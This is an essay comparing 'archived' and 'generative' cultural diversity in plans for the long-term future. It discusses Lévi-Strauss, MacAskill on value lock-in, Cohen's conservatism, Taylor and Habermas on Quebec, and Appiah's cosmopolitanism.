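# Archived and generative diversity: should a long future preserve existing cultures or keep producing new ones?

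## Two things that preserving pluralism can mean

Cultural pluralism is the coexistence of many ways of life, and many ideas about what is worth doing, within one society or one world. People who plan for the distant future often promise to preserve it. This can mean that today's cultures should still exist in a thousand years, or that people then should still be able to create their own cultures, whether or not any of today's survive.

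The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss made an early and unusually blunt choice between these readings in *Race et Histoire* (1952), a short book he wrote for a UNESCO campaign against racial prejudice. Its closing pages describe a world threatened by monotony and uniformity. He grants that international institutions have seen the danger, but argues that it will not be enough for them to cherish local traditions and keep the past alive a little longer. They must save "the fact of diversity", he writes, and not "the historical content that each age has given it", because no age can make that content last beyond its own time.

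Lévi-Strauss bases this view on an account of how cultures advance, which the intellectual historian Hugo Lopes Williams explains through the book's own gambling analogy. Roulette players at different tables who all want the same run of numbers will complete it sooner if they pool their results than if they play alone. Cultures likewise combine inventions they get from one another, whether through friendly exchange, trade, war or colonial rule, and a culture's chance of putting together a large set of them depends on how many partners it has and how much they differ. Lévi-Strauss calls this process contradictory because people must collaborate to progress, but their contributions become alike as they collaborate. He thinks a society can delay this by developing new differences inside itself (his main example, which he is uncomfortable with, is social inequality) or by bringing new partners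 into the coalition, willingly or by force. He also imagines a diversification that keeps renewing itself, each time on a different plane and in forms that continue to surprise people.

This is harsher than a general fondness for variety. International institutions have a double task in his view, part liquidation and part awakening. They should ease the passing of what he calls "dead diversities", the worthless remains of old modes of collaboration, and should prune and even amputate where they must. New forms cannot copy the old ones without turning insipid. Someone who lives among those remains will want to know who decides which diversities are dead, and the closing pages offer no test. (He came back to the subject in a 1971 UNESCO lecture, which caused a scandal.)

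### Records, communities and the making of cultures

A culture consists of the beliefs, customs, techniques and institutions that members of a group learn from one another and that set their life apart from other people's. A value is something that people consider good, right or worth pursuing, and that they use to judge what to do. Differences in culture do not always match differences in values. Neighbours with different languages and food may agree about honesty, while members of a single culture may disagree for centuries about the status of women. Anthropologists have mostly worried about the loss of cultures, while philosophers of the long-term future mostly write about values.

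Archived diversity consists of existing cultures and values that people keep unchanged or on record. Generative diversity is variety that people continually renew, because they can still form, change and abandon cultures and values. Neither label is standard, but Lévi-Strauss drew the same contrast and favored generative diversity.

The archive takes two forms, records and preserved communities. A record is stored information about a culture, such as a dictionary, a film of a wedding or a loom in a museum, and nobody has to live by it. A preserved community is a living group whose way of life is deliberately kept close to its present form, often by the members themselves. Lévi-Strauss describes how the two differ for an observer. Anyone can become an ethnographer and share the life of a society that exists now, but even a historian can know a vanished civilisation only through the writings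 and monuments that it or other societies left behind. Many societies left almost nothing, and he thinks an accurate inventory of human cultures would have far more blank boxes than boxes anyone could fill in.

Preserving records rarely gets in the way of generative diversity. Keeping recordings takes money and care, but it leaves everyone free to live differently. A community, however, stays close to its present form only while enough of its members and their children go on living that way. If they do so freely, with a real chance to change their customs or leave, the community is compatible with generative diversity, as one of the ways of life people choose. Preservation conflicts with generative diversity when elders, a government or a well-meaning outsider must prevent a change that members would otherwise make.

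### A hundred cultures in two worlds

The usual measures of diversity cannot distinguish between these aims. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Andy Stirling (2007) looked at how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word "diversity" and found that their uses involve the same three properties.

- Variety is the number of types. It answers the question "how many types of thing do we have?"
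- Balance is how evenly the whole divides among the types. One can write it as a set of fractions that add up to one.
- Disparity is how different the types are from each other. It takes a table of distances, with an entry for every pair.

Diversity requires all of these properties. A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with slightly fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one split evenly among three more similar sources.

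Disparity is awkward to apply to cultures because someone has to decide how different two groups must be before they count as two. Lévi-Strauss had met the same difficulty half a century earlier. The Inca empire in Peru and the kingdom of Dahomey in Africa differ more absolutely than England and the United States do, yet he thought the latter pair must also count as distinct societies. Any figure for the number of cultures therefore depends on how much difference the person counting requires.

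Stirling's three questions are also all about what a system contains at the moment someone looks. An invented example shows how much that leaves out.

In World A, the same 100 cultures last for ten centuries. World B also has 100 cultures, but in each century ten end and ten new ones begin. Suppose that every culture in both worlds has the same number of members, and that the average distance between cultures is the same in both worlds. An observer who visits at the end of any century would then find the same variety (100 cultures), balance (each with one hundredth of the population) and disparity (how much the cultures differ) in both worlds.

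Their histories are nothing alike. By the end of the tenth century World A has contained 100 cultures and World B has contained 100 + (10 × 10) = 200. How many of World B's original cultures remain depends on where the endings fall. If they fall at random, each culture has a nine in ten chance of getting through any given century, and the expected number of survivors is

100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35.

If the newest cultures always end first, 90 of the originals survive, but none do if the oldest always end first. World B need not be hectic, because the average culture there lasts a thousand years if endings are random.

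The example is simplified, because real cultures seldom end on a particular date. A people may keep its name for ten centuries while changing nearly everything else. Someone then has to judge when the old culture has become a new one, which is the disparity problem again, this time between periods rather than places.

Now suppose that people in the two worlds also live equally well in the thousandth year. Anyone who still prefers one world must do so for reasons outside that year. They may value ties to the past. Everyone in World A can follow the customs of ancestors some thirty generations back, while about two thirds of the people in World B belong to cultures that did not exist then. Or they may care how the variety came about. World A may have stayed the same because people loved what they had, or because guards stopped them from leaving. World B's turnover may be the work of founders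 or of conquerors, and its people have tried a hundred ways of life that no one in World A ever saw.

Finally, we can look at what could happen next, which is the hardest to judge from the outside. World B's history shows that its people have been able to start new cultures, but a ruler could stop that tomorrow. World A's people may have had the same ability all along and never cared to use it. Generative diversity depends on this ability, and a long run of new cultures is good evidence that people have it but doesn't guarantee that they will keep it.

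### Both aims in one plan

The philosopher William MacAskill is a leading advocate of including pluralism in plans for the far future. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, practices or institutions, and the standard example is the abolition of slavery. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology*, which explains such change through cultural evolution, describes it as "morally welcome". The definition does not specify who judges whether a change is for the better. MacAskill illustrated this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast by pointing out that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that nobody should treat present Western values as final and lock them in.

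Lock-in is a state in which some values, institutions or division of power persist for a very long time and are very hard to change. MacAskill is mainly concerned with values, which he thinks advanced AI could fix in place because software can copy itself and does not age. A plurality of value systems can lock in, as well as a single one. Matt Johnson's review of the book, published in Quillette as *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), quotes MacAskill's definition, which covers "a single value system, or set of value systems". In the book's online *End Notes*, MacAskill estimates a more than 80 per cent chance that values will lock in at some point, provided that civilisation does not end first, and adds that he is not assuming a single value system. World A might be a locked-in plurality, with a hundred cultures side by side and none of them able to change.

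The long reflection is a proposed long, safe period in which humanity debates what is good before it takes irreversible steps. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted it. It is one proposal for what MacAskill calls a viatopia in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A viatopia is an intermediate stage at which society has not settled its final form but is heading for a future close to the best one possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like.

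MacAskill's plans conflate the two readings of pluralism, sometimes within a few words. In a sentence that Quillette reproduces, he calls for institutions that govern the transition to advanced AI while "preserving a plurality of values and the possibility of desirable moral progress". The plainest reading of the first phrase is that people should keep values they already hold, but moral progress requires giving some of those values up. Abolition, for example, removed support for slavery from the range of respectable opinions, and nobody in this debate wants it restored.

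The detailed proposals lean mostly to the generative side. In the book, MacAskill favours political experiments, including charter cities, which are cities with their own laws and policies. He imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, and would try to cultivate a diversity of cultures as well as institutions. He also calls for free speech and fairly free migration, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports, and likens his political experimentalism to John Stuart Mill's argument for individual liberty and free expression. Archiving is marginal to these proposals. One of the *End Notes* acknowledges that a full account of how to benefit the long term would include "records of languages and cultures", which the book does not discuss, but the note does not mention preserving the communities themselves.

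Forethought's essay *Viatopia* contains the same mixture. MacAskill's provisional list of good conditions includes open options, so that a wide variety of futures remains possible, and people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values. It also includes debate in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Open options could mean living examples of every present way of life or the freedom to invent others, and the essay doesn't specify which. If better arguments do win, moral beliefs may well become less varied. Stability also requires holding something fixed. MacAskill's book calls this last difficulty the "lock-in paradox", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. People must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of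 values. This is coherent. Johnson's example in Quillette is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which has stood for more than 230 years and still protects people who want to say something new. But such a plan has to specify which things stay fixed and which stay free, and the phrase "preserving pluralism" does not.

MacAskill hopes for a future whose values are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, argues that keeping a plurality of values for that purpose is different from accepting that moral disagreement runs deep and will last. Accepting it would mean, at the least, tolerating people who are close-minded and averse to moral risk, and he finds no theory in MacAskill's book of how to live with them. Many preserved communities are likely to be of this sort. They do not regard their way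 of life as an experiment, and they would not say that its value lies in what others might learn from it or in what it might become.

The main views differ on what is valuable about pluralism. Some people think existing cultures should continue intact, while others think members should be free to remake them. Some want as many kinds of good life as possible to be lived. Mill and his followers value new ways of life because they teach people about what is good. Others would steer cultural change, or even end it once humanity has found the right values.

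## The case for keeping existing cultures intact

Most people who want a culture to continue are thinking of their own. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford who disliked the British Conservative Party, made a more general argument for their side in an essay he finished in 2009, the year he died. Michael Otsuka (2012) recounts in his *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings that Cohen wrote the essay in response to a proposal that his college, All Souls, accept outside money. In one version, Cohen replaced All Souls with a fictional college because he feared readers would mock the argument as a defence of his own elite institution.

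In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In one of his examples, someone destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. The world then contains more beauty, but a person who makes this exchange happily has treated the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). Cohen thinks people should care about the valuable thing itself, and not only about the value in it. If he is right, they have a reason to regret its destruction, whatever replaces it.

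Cohen distinguishes two ways of caring about a thing beyond the amount of value it contains. A thing has particular value when it is valuable and matters as that specific thing. It has personal value when it matters because of its tie to someone, as Cohen's favourite pencil eraser did to him, though he did not think it especially good. A culture can have both. A Breton may love the Breton language because her grandmother spoke it, while someone with no link to Brittany may still think this particular language is worth keeping.

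Cohen also holds, more vaguely, that people should accept some things as given. He calls an attitude of universal mastery "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane" (quoted in Quigley 2024, *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*). Quigley interprets this in practical terms, saying that someone who is always looking for a better spouse, home or club will probably be less happy than someone content with the ones they have, even if the search often succeeds.

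The bias has limits. In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader (2013) expresses it as the condition that a replacement is justified only if its extra value is greater than the bias. For example, if an existing culture had a value of 100 and the bias were 10, a new culture worth 105 would not justify losing the old one, but one worth 115 would. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure cultures this way. Cohen declines to say how large the bias should be, comparing himself to a cook who cares more about a cake's ingredients than about their proportions. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, objects that how much one value counts against another is surely a philosophical question too. The size of the bias is close to being the main question for a plan that covers a thousand years, since a small bias would block very few changes.

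### Wanting a tradition to last

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler illustrates a gap in Cohen's argument with a painter called Jill. Jill cares about paintings themselves, not about raising the world's total of beauty, but she wants to paint new ones. Quigley adds that she might even destroy one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill doesn't treat paintings as vessels for beauty, but she isn't a conservative either, so something else has to explain why existing things should come first.

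Scheffler's explanation rests on what it means to value something. A person can believe that an opera house is valuable and hardly mind when it closes, but someone who values it is attached to it, would grieve to lose it, and sees reasons to keep it going. Scheffler thinks it is hard to make sense of a person who values things but never sees any reason to preserve them. He also holds that people can be attached only to what they are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with what does not yet exist. People therefore cannot value a future replacement in the same way now, even if they would come to love it just as much.

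Traditions meet this wish for things to last. In "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler describes them as joint efforts by many generations to keep alive what their members value. A participant can help sustain something that began long before she was born, and can expect others to continue it after her death. She also inherits more experience than anyone could acquire in a single lifetime. Someone who leaves a tradition to design a life from scratch gives up all of this, although she may gain other things.

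In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) claims that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future depend on our present attachments and on our disposition to preserve what we value. If so, anyone who plans for people a thousand years away is already relying on a conservative motive. It would be odd for such a planner to want those people to exist and flourish but not care whether anything we love reaches them.

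### Quebec's future French speakers

In his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explains why a culture is more than one good among many for its members. People work out who they are in conversation with others, using languages they did not invent, which for Taylor include art, gesture and love. Some goods can only be enjoyed together. Taylor credits the eighteenth-century German writer Johann Gottfried Herder with the idea that a people, like a person, has its own way of being human and should be true to it.

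Taylor's main case is Quebec. Its laws kept French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and restricted commercial signs in other languages. Helping people who want to use French could justify a milder policy, but Taylor thinks Quebec's policy of survival also tries to create members of the community, by making sure that future generations will identify as French speakers.

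This policy is the clearest case of a government acting on the wish that Scheffler describes, and here the wish begins to burden others, because some parents would have preferred an English school. Children not yet born have no attachment to French, and most of them would presumably grow up content in English. The policy therefore rests on what present Quebecers value, and on the belief that French culture in Quebec is good and should continue.

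Charles Taylor argues that a society can pursue a shared goal such as preserving a culture and still be liberal, so long as it respects people who do not share the goal and protects fundamental rights such as life, due process, free speech and religious freedom. He thinks choosing the language of a shop sign should not be treated as equally fundamental. Jürgen Habermas replied that a state can make a culture's survival possible but cannot guarantee it without taking away its members' freedom to reject that culture.

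### The assimilation machine

Quebec's laws override some people's wishes, but a 2002 thought experiment by the philosopher Neil Levy asks whether anything is lost when everyone is willing. As Baum and Owe (2024) summarise it in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, a machine painlessly turns members of a disadvantaged minority culture into members of the dominant one, for example Inuit or Aboriginal Australians into Western, English-speaking liberals. They all agree to it, and they may even be better off afterwards because they gain the advantages of belonging to the majority, but once everyone has gone through, the minority culture no longer exists.

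Levy observes that this still seems bad, and Baum and Owe agree. He argues that the loss of diversity doesn't explain why, using an argument Elliott Sober had made about species. Some environmentalists object to the extinction of any species, but in a world with a great many species, each extinction reduces diversity only a little. Likewise, if one culture out of a hundred goes through the machine, diversity falls by one per cent, which is far too little to explain people's dismay at the end of Inuit culture.

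Suppose that, in the hundred-cultures example, an equally large and distinctive new culture starts on the day the old one ends. Diversity has not fallen, yet few people would think that the new culture made up for the loss. Baum and Owe accept the argument as plausible but point out that it shows just that diversity is not the only reason to value a culture. Diversity may still have some value of its own.

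Personal value doesn't explain the intuition very well either, because the machine removes people's attachments along with their culture, so they come out missing nothing. Their neighbours may miss it, but we can imagine neighbours who don't care. The remaining explanation is particular value. Inuit culture was a fine thing, and it no longer exists. In support, Nebel writes that he doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but that he would be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it, even to make room for things he does value.

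There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Governments in Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families to assimilate them, and a reader who pictures the machine may be reacting to that history rather than to the painless version. The intuition also doesn't settle what anyone may do about the loss. A loss can be real even if nobody is entitled to prevent it, and other reasons can outweigh Cohen's reasons for keeping things. David McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism* (2019), sees a conflict of this kind in Cohen's own philosophy. Cohen also believed that it is unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, and McPherson argues that this is at odds with accepting the world as given. Birth into a disadvantaged minority looks like such bad luck, and the machine would remove the disadvantage.

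### Is a culture more like a statue or a conversation?

The argument clearly supports preserving living communities more than preserving records. Even if a complete archive of Inuit songs, tools and stories existed alongside the assimilation machine, the loss would be almost as great. A recording may also have particular value, but it is different from the life it records.

It is harder to say how far a living community may change. Nebel points out that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on the pavement for ever, and Cohen himself made exceptions for bonfires and shooting stars, because it is in their nature to change and disappear. Cultures change too, and preserving one is more like letting people continue a conversation than like leaving a statue alone. Nebel suggests that it can be bad for a conversation to end before it has achieved its aim, but not bad for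 it to end when it has run its course. On this model, Cohen's followers should protect cultures from conquest, forced schooling and sudden poverty, but should not try to stop members from changing their customs. That position is attractive, but it gives up most of the idea of keeping cultures intact. There is also a limit to how much any culture can change and still be the same culture. Nebel imagines All Souls admitting undergraduates, hosting children's birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock label. At some point the old college would no longer exist, even if its name survived.

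Conquest raises a further problem for Cohen's bias towards what exists. Once one culture has replaced another, the bias favours the newcomer over restoring what was lost. Quigley notes that Cohen accepted this consequence and saw it as a shortcoming. Quigley prefers to ground the bias in attachment, which lasts for a while after its object is gone. People who remember a suppressed language have a special reason to bring it back, and the reason fades as they or their children become attached to the new one. This fits how people feel, but it also means that the argument will favour an occupier's culture if the occupation lasts long enough.

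Cohen's bias protects only existing things that are valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve slavery. Nebel similarly points out that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but nobody has any reason to want them to go well. Real cultures mix good and bad, however. A marriage custom may hold a village together and also keep its women poor. Cohen's argument gives reformers a reason to keep the good in the custom and remove the rest, but it doesn't give them a way to distinguish the two.

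Cohen does not discuss existing things that are bad, and Bader finds a deeper puzzle there. If good things get a bonus for existing, bad things might deserve an equal penalty. Suppose the penalty is 3 and an existing practice has a value of −10. The practice then counts as −13, so replacing it with a worse one worth −12 looks like an improvement. Once the new practice exists, it counts as −15, and one worth −14 looks better still. A society that kept making such replacements could become steadily worse. Cohen's defenders can reply that the bias applies only to valuable things, but they then need to explain why.

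The argument gives the least support to creating new cultures. Bader explains that Cohen's bias can cover future things, but only those that will exist whatever people now choose, so it doesn't cover a culture that people are still deciding whether to found. Nebel's version of conservatism rests on what is good for the valuable thing itself. He holds that coming into existence cannot be better for anything than never existing, so concern for cultures would give no reason to start more of them. Quigley allows a small exception. Someone who has spent years designing a dream house is already attached to it, and there is a special reason to build that house rather than a slightly better one. The founders of a new community may be in the same position.

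Scheffler argued that people would be dismayed to learn that humanity would die out soon after their own deaths. In *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2013), the philosopher Seana Valentine Shiffrin suggests that this dismay would be less about losing particular projects than about the end of the human practice of valuing. If she is right, the case for keeping existing cultures intact is weaker, because new cultures can continue the practice people most want to pass on as well as old ones can. Scheffler's supporters can reply that people value particular things, such as a song or a festival, and that someone willing to swap any of them for an equivalent would hardly be valuing them at all.

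### What World B has lost

World A keeps the same hundred cultures for ten centuries, while World B replaces ten of its hundred every century. Both contain 100 × 10 = 1,000 culture-centuries, so they would tie if all that mattered were how long valuable things exist. But a hundred cultures end in World B and none in World A. If the cultures replaced each century are chosen at random, about 65 of that hundred are original cultures and about 35 began later.

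Quigley describes a test case from O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) for whether the endings matter in themselves. In one history, something valuable has always existed and then ceases to exist. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Past and future are both endless, so it exists equally long in each history, but only the first contains a destruction. O'Brien argues that people who share Cohen's attitude will prefer the second history, and that this supports Cohen better than Cohen's own examples do. Quigley is less sure how much the case shows. Cohen had said that every sane person has some conservative bias, but Quigley doubts that someone who saw no difference between the two histories would be insane.

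If O'Brien is right, World B has lost something a hundred times. Bader explains why Cohen's bias also implies opposite choices before and after each loss. Suppose again that the old culture is worth 100, plus a bonus of 10 because it already exists, and that a possible successor is worth 105. Before the change, people should keep the old culture, because 110 is more than 105. Once the successor exists, it gets the bonus too, and people should keep it because 115 is more than 110. The people who resisted the change were right, and their grandchildren are right not to want to undo it. The grandchildren still have Cohen's original reason for regret, because the culture that ended was a particular thing and theirs is a different one.

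## The case for letting members remake their cultures

According to Cohen's argument, the end of a valuable culture is a loss even if its members chose to end it. Other philosophers think a culture is worth having only while its members can question it, change it or leave. Most are liberals, who hold that individual people are what ultimately matters and that cultures matter because of what people get from them.

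### The freedom to refuse an inheritance

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) makes this case in "Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State", his reply to Taylor on Quebec. The English text is in *Multiculturalism* (1994), by Taylor, Appiah and colleagues. Taylor wrote of keeping a people distinct "not just now but forever". Habermas thinks the "forever" undermines the reason for protecting cultures.

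That reason concerns individuals. Like Taylor, Habermas thinks that people's identities depend on a shared language and way of life, so a state that wants to protect people has to protect these too. This can take a lot of public effort, including subsidies, public services and self-administration, and he thinks endangered indigenous cultures have an extra claim because the majority took over their countries. But all of this is for the members' sake, and not what he calls "a kind of preservation of species by administrative means".

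Unlike a species, a culture continues only if the people who grow up in it find it convincing and carry it on in their own way. A state can support this, for example by paying for schools and punishing discrimination, but it can't make people find their culture convincing. To guarantee a culture's survival, it would have to ensure that young people carried the culture on whatever they came to think of it, which would take away what Habermas calls their "freedom to say yes or no". He adds that people need this same freedom to make a heritage their own. Under a guarantee, they might go on performing the customs, but nobody could tell whether they still believed in them.

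The argument combines a moral claim with a prediction that, in modern societies, a tradition will last only if its members can criticise it and learn from others. Habermas points out that industrialisation crushed the way of life of Europe's rural labourers, while the urban culture of the nineteenth century kept some of its features only by transforming itself. He applies this even to fairly closed groups such as the Pennsylvania Amish. His examples come from a period of rapid economic change, and they don't show that a determined government could never keep a culture from changing. But the moral claim doesn't depend on the prediction. A state that did freeze a culture for a thousand years would deny some thirty generations the freedom to remake it.

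Habermas's constitution would let people continue their parents' way of life, transform it, ignore it or break with it, without suffering discrimination for growing up in it. But the state could tolerate only traditions whose followers accept that reasonable people may disagree with them, so the constitution would not suit every existing culture. Believers would not have to treat their faith as a hypothesis, but they could not force it on anyone.

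### What stayed the same in Quebec

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka also starts from individual freedom, but concludes that minority cultures need special protection. In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), he argues that freedom requires options, and that people learn from their own culture, largely through its language, what the options are and why anyone would want them. He calls a culture in this role a cultural structure, and distinguishes it from the culture's character, meaning the beliefs, norms and institutions its members favour at a particular time. He thinks governments should protect the structure of a culture and let its members decide its character.

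Kymlicka's example is Quebec's Quiet Revolution of the 1960s. Until then, the Catholic Church was the main force in French-Canadian nationalism. Within about a decade, the provincial government took over much of the Church's role in schools and hospitals, and a great many people stopped going to Mass. French speakers still had a society in which they could live full lives in French. Kymlicka therefore says the structure survived while its character changed drastically.

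Protecting the structure can mean treating groups differently. Kymlicka argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people find it very hard to give up their own culture for another, and that members of a minority have less secure access to theirs than members of the majority do. He concludes that justice entitles minority members to protections that the majority doesn't need.

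Quebec also shows where the distinction becomes unclear. Before 1960, religion and language together united French speakers across Canada. Once religion mattered less, those in Quebec felt less solidarity with those in other provinces. One could say that a single French-Canadian structure changed its character, or that it broke up and left a Quebec structure in its place. It is also unclear whether Quebecers would be changing the character of their culture or ending it if most of them gradually chose to speak English. The philosopher Eamonn Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, calls the original argument "seriously underspecified" and thinks Kymlicka's later work solved some of its problems but created others.

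Alan Patten's *Rethinking Culture* (2011) offers another way to tell cultural change from cultural loss. He defines a culture as what people share because the same formative influences have shaped them. A culture continues to the extent that its members still control how the next generation grows up. By this test, the Quiet Revolution was a change, because French-speaking Quebecers were in charge of their children's upbringing before and after it. Canada's removal of Indigenous children, by contrast, destroyed cultures, even if the children remembered many customs. Patten's test avoids having to decide how much change is too much, but it leaves open how much control over upbringing parents should have when a child disagrees with them.

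### Borrowed silk

Kymlicka assumes that people need a culture of their own to choose from. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disputes this in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), which builds on the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self as a mixture. Waldron agrees that people need cultural materials to make sense of their choices, but says these can come from many places. A woman might get her idea of courage from Homer and her idea of marriage from a Punjabi grandmother, and live coherently with both. He warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged" and that loyalty to them can consist of old hatreds as much as old customs. He also thinks that protecting a culture from change saves part of it but destroys its ability to produce a history, which many people would find the most interesting thing about it.

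Contact with outsiders may even be necessary for the freedom Kymlicka wants. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, an essay that draws on Waldron, argues that people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. If someone has never encountered an alternative to her tradition, her acceptance of it is weak evidence that she would choose it over others.

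The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah grew up in Kumasi, a city in Ghana, and is suspicious of the idea of an authentic culture. In *The Case for Contamination* (2006), he points out that Kumasi's traditional kente cloth has always contained imported silk. Many of the fabrics people consider typically West African derive from Javanese batiks that the Dutch sold there in the nineteenth century, and Herero women in Namibia adapted their traditional dress from the clothes of German missionaries. Preservationists who want to protect a culture's original version therefore have to pick a date, and their choice will reflect their own tastes. Appiah takes the word "contamination" from the critics of Terence, a Roman playwright who combined several Greek plays into one Latin one, and uses it as praise.

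Appiah is happy to pay for drumming classes, restore old films and record oral stories, but he opposes keeping people themselves "authentic". He would ask the Zao whether Vietnam should ban baseball caps so that they keep wearing their red headdresses. A preservationist may reply that the Zao have no real choice, because cheap Western clothes are all they can afford. Appiah accepts that this would be a problem, but says that the problem is poverty. If the Zao become richer and still wear T-shirts, he thinks that's up to them. He feels similarly about the Asante farming families around Kumasi, whose elders could once order the young to stay and work the land. He sympathises with their sadness, but would neither force the children to stay nor subsidise the old life indefinitely.

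In *Immigration and the Significance of Culture*, Scheffler (2009; first published 2007) defends what he calls Heraclitean pluralism, after the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that everything flows. On this view, cultures are always changing and most people have ties to more than one. Immigrants and the society they join will change each other, and neither side has a general right to stop this. Immigrants are entitled to the same basic liberties, opportunities and fair share of resources as everyone else, but not to special cultural rights. Scheffler has also argued that valuing something involves wanting to preserve it. The two positions are compatible because a tradition's members must continually apply what they inherited to circumstances their ancestors never met, so wanting to preserve a tradition partly means wanting people to keep revising it.

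### What the unborn could complain about

In the volume that includes Habermas's essay, Appiah examines what people want when they want their culture to survive. If Canada paid unrelated people on a South Pacific island to speak Quebec French and keep up Quebec customs, hardly anyone in Quebec would be satisfied, because people there want their own descendants to do it. Appiah finds this wish suspect because it is about how particular other people will live. If parents in Britain want their daughter to accept an arranged marriage and she refuses, he sides with the daughter. He thinks a whole generation has no more right than those parents to impose a way of life on its children, and even less right to impose one on later generations.

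The philosopher David Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, doubts that the benefit to later generations can settle whether a culture should be preserved. Jewish immigrants to America from eastern Europe had an interest in reading Yiddish newspapers. Their children grew up reading English and mostly had no such interest, though they might have had one if the culture had been passed on to them. We can't decide whether to pass on a culture by asking what later generations will need, because their needs will depend on whether we pass it on.

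Heyd raises a similar difficulty for the popular idea that children have a right to an open future. He relies on Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. When a choice determines which people will exist, it is hard to say that it made any of them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. Heyd believes that even upbringing can fix a child's identity deeply enough to cause this problem. The problem seems unavoidable over a thousand years, since any large cultural policy affects who meets whom and therefore who is born. Nobody in the year 3000 will be able to say that she would have been better off if Quebec had passed different language laws in the twentieth century.

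This seems to weaken a claim to an inheritance more than a claim to freedom. Suppose guards stop a woman in World A from founding a new community in the tenth century. She already exists, and they are making her life worse now, so her complaint doesn't depend on comparing herself with someone in another history. Planners who foresee this have a reason not to set up the guards. A woman who grows up without French may regret it even if nobody has stopped her from learning it.

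Still, members can't make a culture out of nothing. Appiah himself says that children "do not begin with values of their own". They build their identities from the options their society gives them, and adults have to teach them something before they can choose. Future people therefore need languages, stories, skills and living examples to have any real power to create. We can owe them this inheritance as material to work with, without expecting them to keep it unchanged.

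Education also makes it harder to judge whether people are free. Appiah admits that adults can, to some extent, raise children who will want to continue their culture, so each generation may consent to a tradition because its parents raised it to. He wants the state to educate children and to protect their growing independence against their parents and churches, but he accepts that the schools will then teach values of their own. A liberal school system produces people who are used to choosing, much as Quebec's laws were meant to produce French speakers. Liberal schooling still seems the better policy, because graduates who learn to question their upbringing can also question their schooling. But a devout parent could rightly object that it isn't neutral.

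### When everyone chooses and a language dies

People can choose freely and still choose on unequal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that modern states are built around the language and culture of their dominant groups, which leaves minorities with barriers that the majority doesn't face. A parent may choose a majority-language school because good jobs require that language. Each family that does so leaves the others with fewer people to speak the minority language with, which makes the next family more likely to follow. The minority language may disappear even if every parent would have preferred that all the families keep it.

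Appiah's headdress example obscures this problem, because a Zao woman can wear hers whatever her neighbours wear, but she needs other speakers to hold a conversation. The Zao may give a different answer when asked together than when asked one at a time. This gives liberals a reason to support some language laws, which let living speakers do together what none of them can do alone. Habermas can accept much of this, since he allows for subsidies and self-administration and would object only to laws that make the result permanent. Heyd concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell whether a culture is fading from within or giving way to outside pressure.

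Crooked Timber's *Cultural anxieties about migration* (2015) presents contact between unequal groups as less dangerous. Open borders have not made the French, Germans, Scots or Welsh disappear, and the post argues that the modern cases of vanished peoples involved deliberate state projects such as colonialism, genocide and forced relocation. This is a useful corrective to talk of fragile cultures, but the French and Germans have powerful states of their own. The Irish are still a people although most of them now speak English at home, so whether free contact is harmless depends on whether we count peoples or languages.

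In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha raises a different worry about power. He objects that Western liberal norms become "the measure and mentor of minority cultures", and that this hides the traditions of reform and resistance those cultures already have. The objection is stronger against outsiders who decide that a community isn't open enough and set out to fix it than against the view that members should be able to remake their culture, since that view is supposed to protect local reformers.

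### More choice in fewer kinds of place

Mixing also increases variety within communities while reducing variety between them. Imagine ten isolated villages, each with a different way of life. A road then connects them, each village has room for six ways of life, and people everywhere settle on the same six. Every villager now has six options instead of one, but the villages are alike and four of the original ways of life have ended. If the villages had settled on different sets of six, all ten could have survived. This loss can happen without anyone being forced to change.

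Appiah grants part of this. The more uniform villages around Kumasi are less distinctive than they were a century ago, and he thinks this is mostly because more people have clean water, medicine and schools. He adds that the villagers keep inventing new differences, including slang, hairstyles and sometimes religions. A critic could fairly ask whether new slang or hairstyles make up for the loss of a religion.

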